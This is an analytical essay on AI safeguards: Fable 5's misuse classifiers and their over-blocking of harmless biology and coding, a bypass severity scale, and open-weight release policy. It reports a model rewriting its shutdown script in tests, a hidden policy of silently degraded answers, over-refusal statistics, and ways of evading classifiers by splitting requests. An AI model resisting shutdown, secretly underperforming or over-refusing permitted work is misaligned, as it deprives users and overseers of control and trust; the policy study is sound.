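Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, with new classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model by training another on its answers. When a classifier flags a request in Anthropic's own apps, an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the app tells the user. Developers who use the API get a refusal with a reason, unless they have arranged for another model to take over.

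Rerouting a blocked request to another model withholds only the difference in capability between the two models. In cybersecurity that difference is large. In a test on known flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos 5 produced a complete working exploit in 88.4% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%, according to the system card. Rerouted users still have a capable assistant, but attackers lose most of what made Fable 5 attractive. In another exploit-writing test, in which nobody tried to evade the safeguards, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 sessions, but took an average of 27 turns to do so.

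Anthropic later published the four categories into which it sorts cybersecurity requests.

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, theft of data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other available models can't | Block, until Anthropic can limit access to known good users |
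| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analysing malware, education | Allow, apart from mistakes |

Penetration testers break into a client's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do. Anthropic accepts that this is everyday security work and that even some prohibited techniques have defensive uses. It prohibits those techniques because they help attackers far more than defenders.

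The blocks on low-risk requests are mostly deliberate. They make up the safety margin, which Anthropic made much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Using a crude classifier would let the company release the model's other abilities immediately, and it could refine the classifier later.

The margin soon grew again. Researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws that it should have declined to look for, and after the government learned of this, it issued the order that took the model offline in June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the remedy, a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding and debugging. Anthropic's tests found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws. On that evidence, the new classifier hindered ordinary programmers without withholding anything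 from attackers that they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic may still have been right to add it, because someone might have extended the technique to more dangerous tasks, but that is a much weaker justification than stopping an attack that only Fable 5 made possible.

### Who gets blocked

At launch, Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. That is up to a hundred times the 0.05% in the 2026 paper, even though Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers use the same two-stage design. Part of the gap arises because Anthropic counted sessions, each of which can contain many requests. Most of the rest is probably because Anthropic chose to cover more subjects. Fable 5's classifiers initially covered almost all of biology, while the paper's screened for help with weapons of mass destruction.

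A tester who publishes as seconds0 gave Fable 5 120 harmless multiple-choice questions from a standard academic test. Its classifiers blocked 43 of them, or 36%, including all 15 questions on high-school biology and 11 of 15 on virology, but none on mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. Opus 4.8 answered all 120. Fifteen questions per subject are too few to give precise rates, but the blocking of all 15 biology questions is unlikely to be chance.

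Programmers had similar trouble. *False Positives*, an article in the trade press, reports that Fable 5 would not check source code for unused lines without first switching to Opus. Words such as "unsafe" and "hook" could trigger a block, which particularly affected people working in C, C++ and Rust. "Unsafe" is an ordinary part of the Rust language. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

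Anthropic's own tests suggest how much performance such users lost to rerouting. On Terminal-Bench, a set of practical programming tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%. Fable 5, which fell back to Opus in about a fifth of attempts, scored 84.3%. The safeguards therefore removed about 70% of Mythos 5's lead over Opus 4.8 on these tasks, although gaps this small are partly noise.

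A user can also trigger a block without typing anything suspicious. On newer Claude models, the checks cover files, web search results and anything else the model reads, according to an Anthropic help page. A person who asks for a summary of a folder may not know which document triggered the block.

On 7 August Anthropic replaced the biology classifier with one retrained on new examples, after consulting experts and rewriting the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail. In its tests, the replacement rerouted about 85% fewer biology-related requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research, which would mean that most of the earlier blocks were unnecessary.

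That doesn't prove that the original decision was wrong. Anthropic argues that it would otherwise have had to hold back the whole model for weeks or months, which would have denied it to everyone, including the biologists. Its tests also gave it reason to be careful. In one exercise on protecting crops from an engineered disease, two of three teams of general biologists using Mythos 5 outperformed all three teams that included specialists. A model that can replace scarce expertise in plant protection might do the same for someone making a weapon. But being too cautious for a time is justified only if the company corrects it quickly, and the August change shows that much needed correcting.

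### Ten attackers in a million requests

Even an accurate classifier blocks mostly honest people when attackers are rare. Suppose that users send 1,000,000 requests and that 10 of them are malicious. A classifier catches 99% of malicious requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the others. It then stops

0.99 × 10 ≈ 10 malicious requests

and

0.01 × 999,990 ≈ 10,000 honest ones.

Although the classifier is right 99% of the time, only about one in a thousand of the requests it blocks comes from an attacker, and the rest come from innocent users.

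Whether this is worth it depends on what the ten attackers would have done. Let h be the expected harm that the provider prevents by stopping one malicious request, and c the cost of one mistaken block. The classifier does more good than harm if

10 × h > 10,000 × c

which means that h must be more than 1,000 times c. Suppose a mistaken block wastes five minutes. Ten thousand of them waste over 800 hours, or about five months of one person's working time. If each malicious request had a 1 in 100,000 chance of leading to an attack that killed 100,000 people, stopping all ten would save ten lives in expectation, and five months of work would be a small price. If the ten people wanted help with an insult or a petty scam, it would be absurd.

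If attackers can get equivalent help from another model, h is close to zero, and even a very low rate of mistaken blocks is too high. So a provider that reports catching 99% of dangerous requests also has to know roughly how many such requests there are, and what attackers do after being blocked, to justify its safeguards. Anthropic's launch post gives the share of sessions affected, but not the share of affected users who meant harm.

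The verdict depends heavily on the numbers. With 1,000 malicious requests in the million instead of 10, the same classifier blocks about ten honest requests for each malicious one. Blocking is therefore probably easier to justify for common cybercrime than the example suggests, although each attack also does less harm. With 10 malicious requests and the 0.05% rate from the 2026 paper, the classifier would block about 500 honest requests instead of 10,000. Rerouting reduces c, because a slightly worse answer is better for the user than no answer.

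The calculation assumes that the 10,000 mistakes are spread randomly across users, but one virologist may be blocked 50 times a week while a novelist never notices the classifier. This weakens the argument, which some philosophers make about gun control, that a restriction is fair if it improves everyone's prospects, because the virologist knows in advance that she will be blocked more often than most users. She may still be better off if there are fewer engineered epidemics, but she has a stronger claim than other users to a way around the block.

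### When the words are the same

Better training can correct some mistaken blocks but not others. For example, a classifier can learn not to block questions about how cells divide, because their content differs from that of requests for help making a pathogen more contagious. The August change mostly corrected mistakes of this kind.

Training can't help distinguish a defender from an attacker when both send the same request, like the one that found the OpenBSD flaw. If 999 penetration testers and one thief ask for the same exploit in the same words, a classifier that reads only the request has to block all of them or none. Anthropic acknowledges that in its high-risk category, the difference between legitimate and harmful work lies in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization".

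Biology has the same problem. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen that causes the disease they want to prevent. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research in which scientists isolated the components of snake venom that make a victim's blood pressure crash. A request for help with either project could look very much like one from someone who wants to spread disease or poison people.

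Asking users to explain themselves doesn't reliably separate legitimate users from malicious ones, because a thief can type "I have permission" as easily as a tester can. The rest of the conversation sometimes provides better evidence, but a patient attacker can make that look legitimate too. Fable 5 therefore continued to divert requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design after August, and Anthropic acknowledged that the model wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Students and patients gained most from the update, while the scientists who could do the most with the model gained least. That will continue unless the provider learns more about those scientists than what they type, which requires restricting access.

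### How serious is a bypass?

People can bypass all of these safeguards, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant. Bypasses can range from one that yields a single harmless answer the safety margin would have blocked to one that unlocks every kind of cyberattack. After the Amazon report, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a common scale, so that companies and governments could agree on how serious a given bypass was.

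The draft scale runs from 0 to 4, and each level is several times more serious than the one below. Anthropic calculates the level by adding up four scores:

- **Capability gain:** how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets and kinds of attack it works for.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to get from the bypass to a working attack.
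- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could learn of it.

Reviewers may raise the resulting level if they think it understates the danger, but they may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the bypass gets a 0, even if it is widely known and very easy to use.

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in a free logging component that a huge number of programs used. The flaw became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. If someone had bypassed a model's safeguards at that time and got it to find the flaw when no other tool could, the bypass would have been severe. Getting the same answer from a model today would give zero capability gain, because the flaw is public and every scanner detects it. Unpatched servers are still in danger, but the model's answer no longer adds to that danger.

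The difference between p₁ and p₀ for the same answer can change over time. A block that prevented real harm in June may only annoy people by December because rival models have caught up, so a provider should keep revising what it blocks. Fable 5's categories partly do this, since finding a flaw counts as high-risk when other available models can't find it and low-risk when they can.

The scale would probably put Amazon's finding at or near the bottom, because weaker models could do the same work. If governments and companies had agreed on the scale by early June, they would at least have had a reason to ask about other models before taking this one offline. But the companies that drafted the scale would have their own products graded on it, and none of its four scores measures how much a fix would harm honest users.

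### Worse answers in secret

Fable 5 also launched with a different kind of safeguard. According to the original system card, the model would give less effective help to people who appeared to be developing leading AI models, for example by designing the systems used to train them. These users would get a worse answer than the model could give, with no sign that it was worse. The card estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Willison (2026) quotes the passage in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* and objects to a model that "silently corrupts its replies".

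Anthropic said it restricted this work because its terms of service already forbade using Claude to build competing models, and because it worried about speeding up developers who might have weaker safeguards. According to a company statement reproduced in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, it kept the safeguards hidden because people can probe a visible one until they find its limits. A visible safeguard therefore has to be robust, which takes time, while a hidden one can be narrower and have very few false positives.

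This argument is better than critics allowed, because secrecy would have spared some honest users a block. When Anthropic gave in, it warned that they might now see more false positives. But users who see a refusal can rephrase the question, complain or try another company, while those who get a deliberately poor answer may spend weeks building on it or conclude that a good idea doesn't work. The company would also have had trouble finding its own mistakes, because users don't complain about blocks they don't know about.

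The damage would have spread well beyond 0.03% of traffic, because once people know that a model sometimes gives bad answers on purpose, they have to wonder whether any bad answer they get was deliberate. A bank may reasonably keep its fraud detection methods secret, but it shouldn't tell a customer that a payment has gone through when it has blocked it. Similarly, Anthropic was entitled to keep the details of its classifier secret, but not to hide that it had acted.

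Anthropic reversed the policy a day after launch. "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize," a spokesperson told Goldman. The company would now send flagged requests to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as it did with those about cybersecurity and biology.

### Private limits on inquiry

Making the safeguard visible fixed the dishonesty, but a company still decided which research its customers could do with its best model. More than a billion people use AI, and a handful of companies run the strongest systems. If those companies all refuse the same question, the effect is close to a ban imposed without a vote or a court hearing.

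There are good reasons not to call blocking answers censorship. A blocked user can still turn to a library, a competitor or, with Fable 5, the weaker model that takes over. Anthropic also loses money when refusals lead biologists to give up on Fable 5, so unlike a government censor, it has a financial reason to narrow its classifiers.

That commercial pressure works only when refusing loses the company business, as blocking biology questions does. Blocking people who want to build rival models protects Anthropic's business instead. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, complained that under the original policy Anthropic would use its best model for its own AI research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same, which would advance the frontier and increase the imbalance of power. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that the policy supported the claim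 that companies exaggerate safety risks to justify monopolies. Anthropic may have been sincere about the danger of a race between developers, but it admits that it is uncertain how severe that danger is. A company is a poor judge of uncertain evidence when one conclusion would hold back its competitors, so restrictions of this kind need outside review more than the others do.

Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, raised a broader concern that concentrating these abilities slows science down. The danger is greatest when one model is far ahead. A cancer researcher who can only use the previous model is at a disadvantage to a rival who has the full one, even if nobody has forbidden any line of research.

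How much this matters depends on what the companies block. If they refuse to write an exploit, people can still learn how the flaw works, argue about who should fix it and criticise the company that left it there. Anthropic lists news, education and questions about past vulnerabilities as benign, so its cybersecurity rules, as written, restrict the means of attack but not understanding. At launch, however, the biology classifier blocked 15 out of 15 high-school questions, which restricted understanding too. If every leading company had done the same, it would have been a serious loss regardless of its legal status.

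It helps when companies publish their rules and tell users when a classifier has acted. Anthropic now does both, and it has called for regulation that applies equally to all leading developers. Companies should also publish their error rates by subject, because a virologist can learn almost nothing from an overall figure of under 5%, and they should let outsiders check those rates. The tester with 120 exam questions did some of this without being asked, which was possible only because Fable 5's biology blocks were visible.

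## Releasing or withholding the weights

Anthropic could correct Fable 5's biology classifier in August because every request to the model passes through the company's servers. A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up that control. People who download the model run it without the server-side safeguards, and a competent user can also remove the refusals trained into it.

Releasing a model's weights also makes its flaws harder to fix. The developer can only publish a better version, and Tse and colleagues note that nobody has to adopt it. Anyone who was using a flaw to do harm will keep the old version.

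Suppose a developer finds out a month after launch that its model gives real help to people breaking into hospital networks. If the developer hosts the model, it can switch the model off, and the damage lasts a month. If it published the weights, the damage lasts until hospitals fix the weaknesses, or until someone else would have published an equally capable model anyway. If that takes seven months and the harm is the same each month, the mistake does seven times as much damage. So a developer should want better evidence of safety before publishing a model's weights than before offering it through an API. Tse and colleagues likewise recommend treating an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one.

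The permanence of a weight release can also protect users. The June order against Fable 5 could not have taken the model away from people running it on their own machines.

### What open weights are good for

Some research requires the weights. To work out how a model represents an idea, for example, researchers have to read and alter the numbers inside it, which an API doesn't allow. Outsiders with the weights can also check a developer's safety claims, using the same tools as an attacker. Tse and colleagues think that giving vetted researchers and auditors controlled access would keep many of the benefits of openness without a public release. That seems right for well-known laboratories, but the developer would be choosing its own critics, and a student with a good idea might never be approved.

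Releasing the weights can also protect privacy, since a clinic that runs the model itself can keep its patient records on site. A developer could offer the same benefit by licensing the weights only to clinics, but each licensed copy would be another chance for the weights to leak.

Open weights also lower prices. The Chinese developer DeepSeek releases most of its weights under the MIT licence, which lets people use, alter and sell them with almost no conditions. Any company with suitable hardware can offer the model to customers, so hosts have to compete on price, and a start-up can build on a system it could not afford to train. Controlled access would lose most of this benefit, because the competition depends on companies being able to host the model without asking permission.

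Governments outside the United States and China have another reason to favor open weights. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) points out that foreign companies can run DeepSeek's models on their own infrastructure without sending sensitive data abroad. The Fable 5 shutdown made this advantage much easier to see. But the independence is only partial, because a country that downloads a model can keep it forever but still depends on the foreign developer for the next one. In the Stanford University brief *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt and Nong (2025) warn that wide adoption of Chinese open-weight models may change which countries rely on which. They also see no guarantee that the Chinese government will keep supporting open releases.

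Defenders can use open weights too. A penetration tester blocked by Fable 5's classifiers can run an open model instead, and a company under attack can adapt one to its own network without waiting for a provider's approval. Tse and colleagues think open release lowers the overall risk only if defences improve faster than attackers gain new abilities. It is far from certain that they will, because a company can take months to install a patch, while an attacker can start using a new model the day it comes out.

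Most of these benefits come from ordinary abilities such as translation, programming and summarising documents. A clinic, for example, doesn't need a model that knows how to make a virus more contagious. If developers could publish models without the most dangerous abilities, they could avoid much of the conflict between openness and safety.

### Building the restriction into the weights

*Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) describes an early attempt to build a model that could be published and do its intended job well but resist retraining for a harmful one. During training, the researchers repeatedly simulated an attacker fine-tuning the model for the harmful task, then adjusted the original weights so that this fine-tuning would work badly while the model stayed good at the permitted task. In their experiment, the permitted task was to infer people's professions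 from their biographies, and the harmful one was to infer their gender. The method largely worked, but the model was small and the attacker in the test behaved much like the simulated one.

Safeguards of this type have held up badly in larger models. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, report that existing methods could consistently be undone within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, where a step is one small adjustment of the weights. Some of these methods try to remove knowledge from a trained model, but they mostly seem to hide it, and a little more training brings it back.

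O'Brien and colleagues, from the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford University, tried to keep the model from learning the material at all. A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which it learns to predict the text in a very large collection of documents. The team removed documents about dual-use biology from this collection and trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights.

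Nobody could read hundreds of millions of documents by hand, so the team filtered them in two stages:

1. A program searched each document for terms from a blocklist, such as "pathogen". It kept every document with fewer than two such terms, which was over 90% of them.
2. A small language model read the rest and estimated how likely each was to contain the unwanted knowledge. The team removed those above a threshold.

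The second stage kept many harmless documents, such as general biology texts, that the blocklist had caught. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training. The team also made a stricter version that skipped the second stage and removed everything the blocklist caught, between 8% and 9% of documents.

The team tested what the models had learned with a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology relevant to weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and ran a second test that didn't show the options together. The filtered models did about as well as chance on that test, while their scores on unrelated subjects hardly changed.

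The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing science by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) on the subject. The filtered models still resisted this training after 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training had lasted. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly weakened the best of those added safeguards, but it had no effect on the filtered models.

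This was a big improvement, but the attack used little computing power, about 17 hours on two high-end chips. A government or a well-funded group could use thousands of times as much. The models were also small and fairly weak by the standards of 2025. A much stronger model might be able to work out some of the missing facts from the biology it was allowed to learn.

O'Brien and colleagues also excluded virology and medical genetics from their test of unrelated subjects, because both overlap with what the filter removes. The test therefore doesn't measure the effect on some of the users who would lose most. A virologist who downloads the model probably gets a poor assistant, though the filter may well make no difference to a novelist. Blocking by a classifier creates the same problem, but Anthropic could retrain its classifier in two months, whereas correcting a filter means training part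 or all of the model again.

### When the user supplies the missing information

A more basic limit of filtering is that filtered models can still read and reason about a text they are given. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology papers, and the filtered models did well when each question came with the abstract of the relevant paper. Connecting such a model to a search engine would have a similar effect.

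O'Brien and colleagues reply that anyone who can find the right text can also read it without the model's help. That reply is more convincing when the attacker needs one fact from one paper than when the attacker can collect fifty papers but lacks the training to combine them, which a capable model is good at doing. The team found that one of the older safeguards, which scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects, did stop the model from using the supplied text. But no combination of defences stopped an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied text.

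This limit can be an advantage on a hosted model. The provider could run a filtered model for everyone and connect it to a database of dual-use biology only when a vetted scientist is using it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) suggests a related arrangement in which the public gets a filtered model and trusted users get a complete one.

Later studies have made filtering look more promising, at least in small models. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Rathi and Radford found that filtering hurt performance on the removed subject more as models got larger, up to 1.8 billion weights, which is encouraging because the worry is about large models. In *DETER* (2026), Glarou and Jaggi alternated ordinary training on filtered text with steps that deliberately made the model worse at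 predicting medical papers. To teach medicine to the resulting billion-weight model, an attacker needed over 20 times as much medical text as with filtering alone.

Medicine was only a convenient stand-in for a dangerous subject, but it illustrates the difficulty of removing knowledge from a model. Developers need to remove a narrow subject without damaging related ones, because no hospital would want a model that was bad at medicine. Tse and colleagues note that researchers still don't know which training texts produce which abilities.

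Developers of biological models already filter training data as a safeguard. The training data for Evo 2, a DNA model, excludes the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. The data for the open version of ESM3, a protein model, excludes many viral proteins. Both developers did this before anyone had tested how much fine-tuning would undo the filtering in models of this kind.

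Filtering training data is probably least useful for cybersecurity. Dangerous biology depends partly on specific facts that a developer can leave out. But finding a flaw in a program takes the same understanding of code as writing and repairing programs, so a model without it would be a bad programmer. The clearest current evidence of danger from open-weight models concerns cyberattacks, so developers can't rely on filtering where they most need a safeguard.

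### Marginal risk

If a developer can't remove a dangerous ability, it has to decide whether publishing a model that has it would make much difference. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argued that the relevant quantity is marginal risk, the amount by which an open model increases danger beyond what existing technology already allows. This is uplift, applied to a decision about release. They proposed six steps for estimating it:

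1. Say exactly who might do what with the model.
2. Describe how big the threat already is without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist against it.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the threat.
5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and the uncertainties.

When Kapoor and colleagues applied the test to earlier studies, they found that many had skipped the comparison. For example, researchers had shown that a model would discuss dangerous pathogens but had not checked whether a web search would have produced the same information. The evidence was better for fake sexual images of real people, which open image generators had made much easier to produce.

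The US government took a similar position that July, when NTIA concluded that the evidence didn't yet justify restricting open weights. It recommended that the government collect evidence about the risks, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and be ready to act if models crossed them.

OpenAI used this kind of reasoning before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how the company tried to do what a capable attacker would do after the release. For biology, its researchers trained the larger model on tasks related to creating a biological threat and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.

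Even after this training, the model did worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had judged below its high-risk threshold in both areas. It did slightly better than other open-weight models at some biology tasks, but the difference was too small to matter much. OpenAI cited these results among its reasons for publishing the weights.

The marginal risk of releasing a model's weights should be judged against what attackers can actually get, such as other open models, search engines and hosted models with their safeguards working as well as they do in practice. A hosted model with the same ability doesn't necessarily give attackers that ability, because the host can refuse requests, monitor use and close accounts. The comparison with o3 reassured OpenAI because o3 was below the company's danger threshold even without safeguards. Nobody could make the same argument by comparing a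 new open model with Mythos 5, which only vetted partners can use.

Judging each release by its marginal risk also overlooks how risk accumulates. If eight successive open models each raise the chance of a serious attack by 10% over the one before, the chance more than doubles (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.1), even though each developer could truthfully say that its own model added little. If each developer also assumes that a rival will publish an equivalent model next month, each will conclude that waiting achieves nothing, although they could give defenders more time by all waiting.

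The test is still the right place to start, but a developer should also record how much danger has built up since a fixed date. It should not treat a competitor's release as certain when the competitor may be waiting to see what the developer does.

### A smaller gap than in 2024

Some of the evidence NTIA was waiting for now exists. Mythos Preview has written exploits, and the open-weight GLM-5.3 has built attacks from published Firefox fixes. The case that open models increase the danger of cyberattacks is therefore much stronger than it was in 2024. The evidence about biology is weaker, because an attacker also has to do difficult laboratory work and nobody can safely test the whole process.

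Open-weight models have also come closer to closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that on 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October, Epoch AI estimated the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

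The two estimates are compatible because they measure different things. An average over many benchmarks can hide a weakness in one area, and open models seem to be weaker at attacking computers than at most other tasks. Raschka's comparison also leaves out closed models that the public can't use. The gap would be longer if the comparison included the strongest models that companies have withheld or given only to vetted partners.

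The gap between closed and open models is a rough estimate of how much time a company gains by withholding its weights. If open models will have the same ability in six months, defenders have six months to use the closed model before attackers can run an equivalent in private. Anthropic tried to use this time by giving Mythos Preview to companies that maintain important software. Almost all the flaws the model had found were still unpatched, so the head start was very useful, provided that the maintainers used it to patch them. If they had done nothing, withholding the weights would only have postponed the attacks.

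A shorter gap makes withholding less valuable but not pointless. Three months is long enough to fix many known flaws but hardly long enough to replace old hospital equipment or build a vaccine factory, so a delay of this length achieves very little against some dangers.

### DeepSeek's three tiers

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy for managing severe risks. The company says it will keep publishing weights, but no longer automatically. It now approves hosting and open release separately, so it may host a model on its website without releasing the weights if it considers open release too risky.

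DeepSeek's policy covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control over a model. For each, according to 赵 (2026) in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛*, the company's evaluators ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in a given release channel reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The third answer can vary by channel, so the company switches off its server-side filters when it tests any model it plans to publish.

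DeepSeek recently commissioned Concordia AI, the safety organisation that wrote the open-weight framework with Z.AI, to test its V4-Pro model. ChinaTechNews reports that, in a test of whether the model would accept being shut down, it tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% of the time with them. Testing only the hosted service would have given a much too favourable picture of the weights. Tse and colleagues left loss of control out of their framework because they saw no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. One test doesn't settle whether it does, but it is a reason to reconsider that decision.

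DeepSeek then compares the model with the strongest open-weight models and the leading closed models available through an API. It puts the model in one of three tiers for each kind of risk.

| Tier | Ability in the risk area | When DeepSeek may publish the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | After the ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | After a red-line analysis, added safeguards, tests without server-side filters, and approval by the ethics committee |
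| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | Only if the red-line analysis finds a documented safety margin, and the committee approves |

A red line is an outcome that DeepSeek treats as unacceptable, and a red-line analysis estimates how close the model comes to making it possible. 程 (2026) reports in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* that DeepSeek considers releasing L2 models in stages and gives priority to safeguards that still work after release, which favours methods such as filtering training data over server-side classifiers. If the remaining risk is too high, the company can pause the release, publish a different version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

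Sorting models by risk area is better than using an overall ranking. A model could be mediocre at most things and still be the best available at writing exploits, which an average score would hide. The tiers also sensibly account for marginal risk, since withholding a weaker model usually protects nobody if people can already download a stronger one.

A slightly weaker model that runs on a laptop may be more dangerous than a stronger one that needs a rack of expensive chips, because many more attackers can use it. If DeepSeek looked only at ability, it could put the laptop model in L1 and publish it with few checks.

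The tiers also depend on what other companies do. When a less careful developer publishes a stronger model, the boundary between L1 and L2 moves up for DeepSeek, and a model that needed the committee's approval may no longer need it. This follows from the logic of substitution, but it lets the least cautious developer weaken everyone else's rules. DeepSeek does record a model's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal contribution, so the committee could detect this drift if it pays attention to the cumulative contribution.

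L3, the strictest tier, may seldom apply, because most of DeepSeek's best models will fall into L2 as long as open models trail closed ones by several months. The committee has the most discretion over L2 models. It has at least seven members, from the company's management and its safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. The committee can also invite outside experts when necessary, 刘 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. But 刘 doubts whether companies will keep promises like these when safety conflicts with profit.

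Outsiders will have difficulty checking DeepSeek's decisions to release models. DeepSeek promises that each model's documentation will list the risks it assessed, summarise the results and give reasons for the release. It also requires the staff who test models to be independent of those who release them. But it relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits, and it doesn't commit to publishing its full analysis of the safety margin for L3 models. Outsiders will therefore know that DeepSeek considered a model safe enough to release, but not always by what margin. Because the company can't reverse a release, an outside review beforehand would be more useful than documentation afterwards.

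Testing without filters is also a weaker check than OpenAI's, because OpenAI retrained its model for the harmful tasks before measuring what it could do. Tse and colleagues recommend such worst-case tests for open-weight models, since a developer needs to know what a skilled attacker could do with the model after altering its weights.

### What export controls can reach

The US government has tried to control weights through export law. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, more than almost any developer had used by then. The rule didn't cover published weights. It also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one, since there is little point in restricting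 a model when people can download a better one.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, two days before most companies had to comply. Open models now trail closed ones by about three months, so an open model could have made a closed one exempt only a few months after the closed one launched. The rule would still have had some use, since it would have covered the newest models when a leak would do the most damage.

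Officials can enforce a licence for unpublished weights because they know which companies have them. For example, an American company would need permission to send a copy to a data centre abroad. After publication, officials have no exporter to license, because copies exist in many countries and the people who share them may never have dealt with the developer. The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worked only because Anthropic still hosted the models.

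Congress could instead ban American companies from publishing powerful weights, if the courts didn't treat publication as protected speech. But the best open-weight models are Chinese. If every American developer had stopped publishing weights by December 2026, attackers could still have downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro, while researchers and small companies would have had fewer models to choose from. A ban might make more sense if American open models became better than Chinese ones, or as part of an agreement with China.

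Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still reduce the risk if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. The most obvious chokepoint is the advanced chips used to train large models, because they are scarce physical objects that a seller can refuse to hand over. Chip controls can slow the development of the next open model, but they do nothing about models that people have already downloaded. They also slow every other use of the same chips, including medical research, so they are much less targeted than a rule about a particular model.

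Governments can also restrict who uses an open model. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. According to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026), the report found that Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor had adopted such models, which are cheap, capable and easy to adapt. The chairs called the trend a security risk, warned that removing the models later would take years, and recommended barring them from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

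Those rules could protect the government from depending on a model that might have hidden flaws. They would do little to prevent misuse, because they bind federal contractors and a criminal with the same weights could ignore them. The chairs also want the United States to build up its own open-weight models, which would give companies like Airbnb an alternative to Chinese suppliers. But American weights couldn't be recalled after release either.

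## Limiting who may use a hosted model

A developer that keeps its model's weights private can decide what the model will do for each customer. This matters most when a classifier can't judge a request by its wording, as when a penetration tester and a thief send identical requests for an exploit. Verified access bases the decision on checks such as a passport or an employer's confirmation, which can sometimes tell the two apart.

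### Matching answers to credentials

Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, proposed a system that would work roughly like this:

1. The provider defines risk categories, such as advanced virology, and publishes the credentials that each one requires.
2. While the model writes an answer, a classifier decides whether the answer belongs to any of these categories.
3. If it does, the system checks the user's credentials and releases the answer only if they match.

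Most answers would fall outside every category, so most people would never have to prove anything. The system would still refuse plainly harmful requests, whatever the user's credentials.

Wybitul's example is a question about which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher needs to know this, but so does someone who wants to alter a virus so that the immune system misses it. In the example, the second person has split the plan into ordinary technical questions to avoid a refusal, and no single question contains enough to justify a classifier blocking it. Under Wybitul's system, the user might need to belong to a recognised research facility to get an answer to any of these questions, so splitting up the plan would not get around the restriction.

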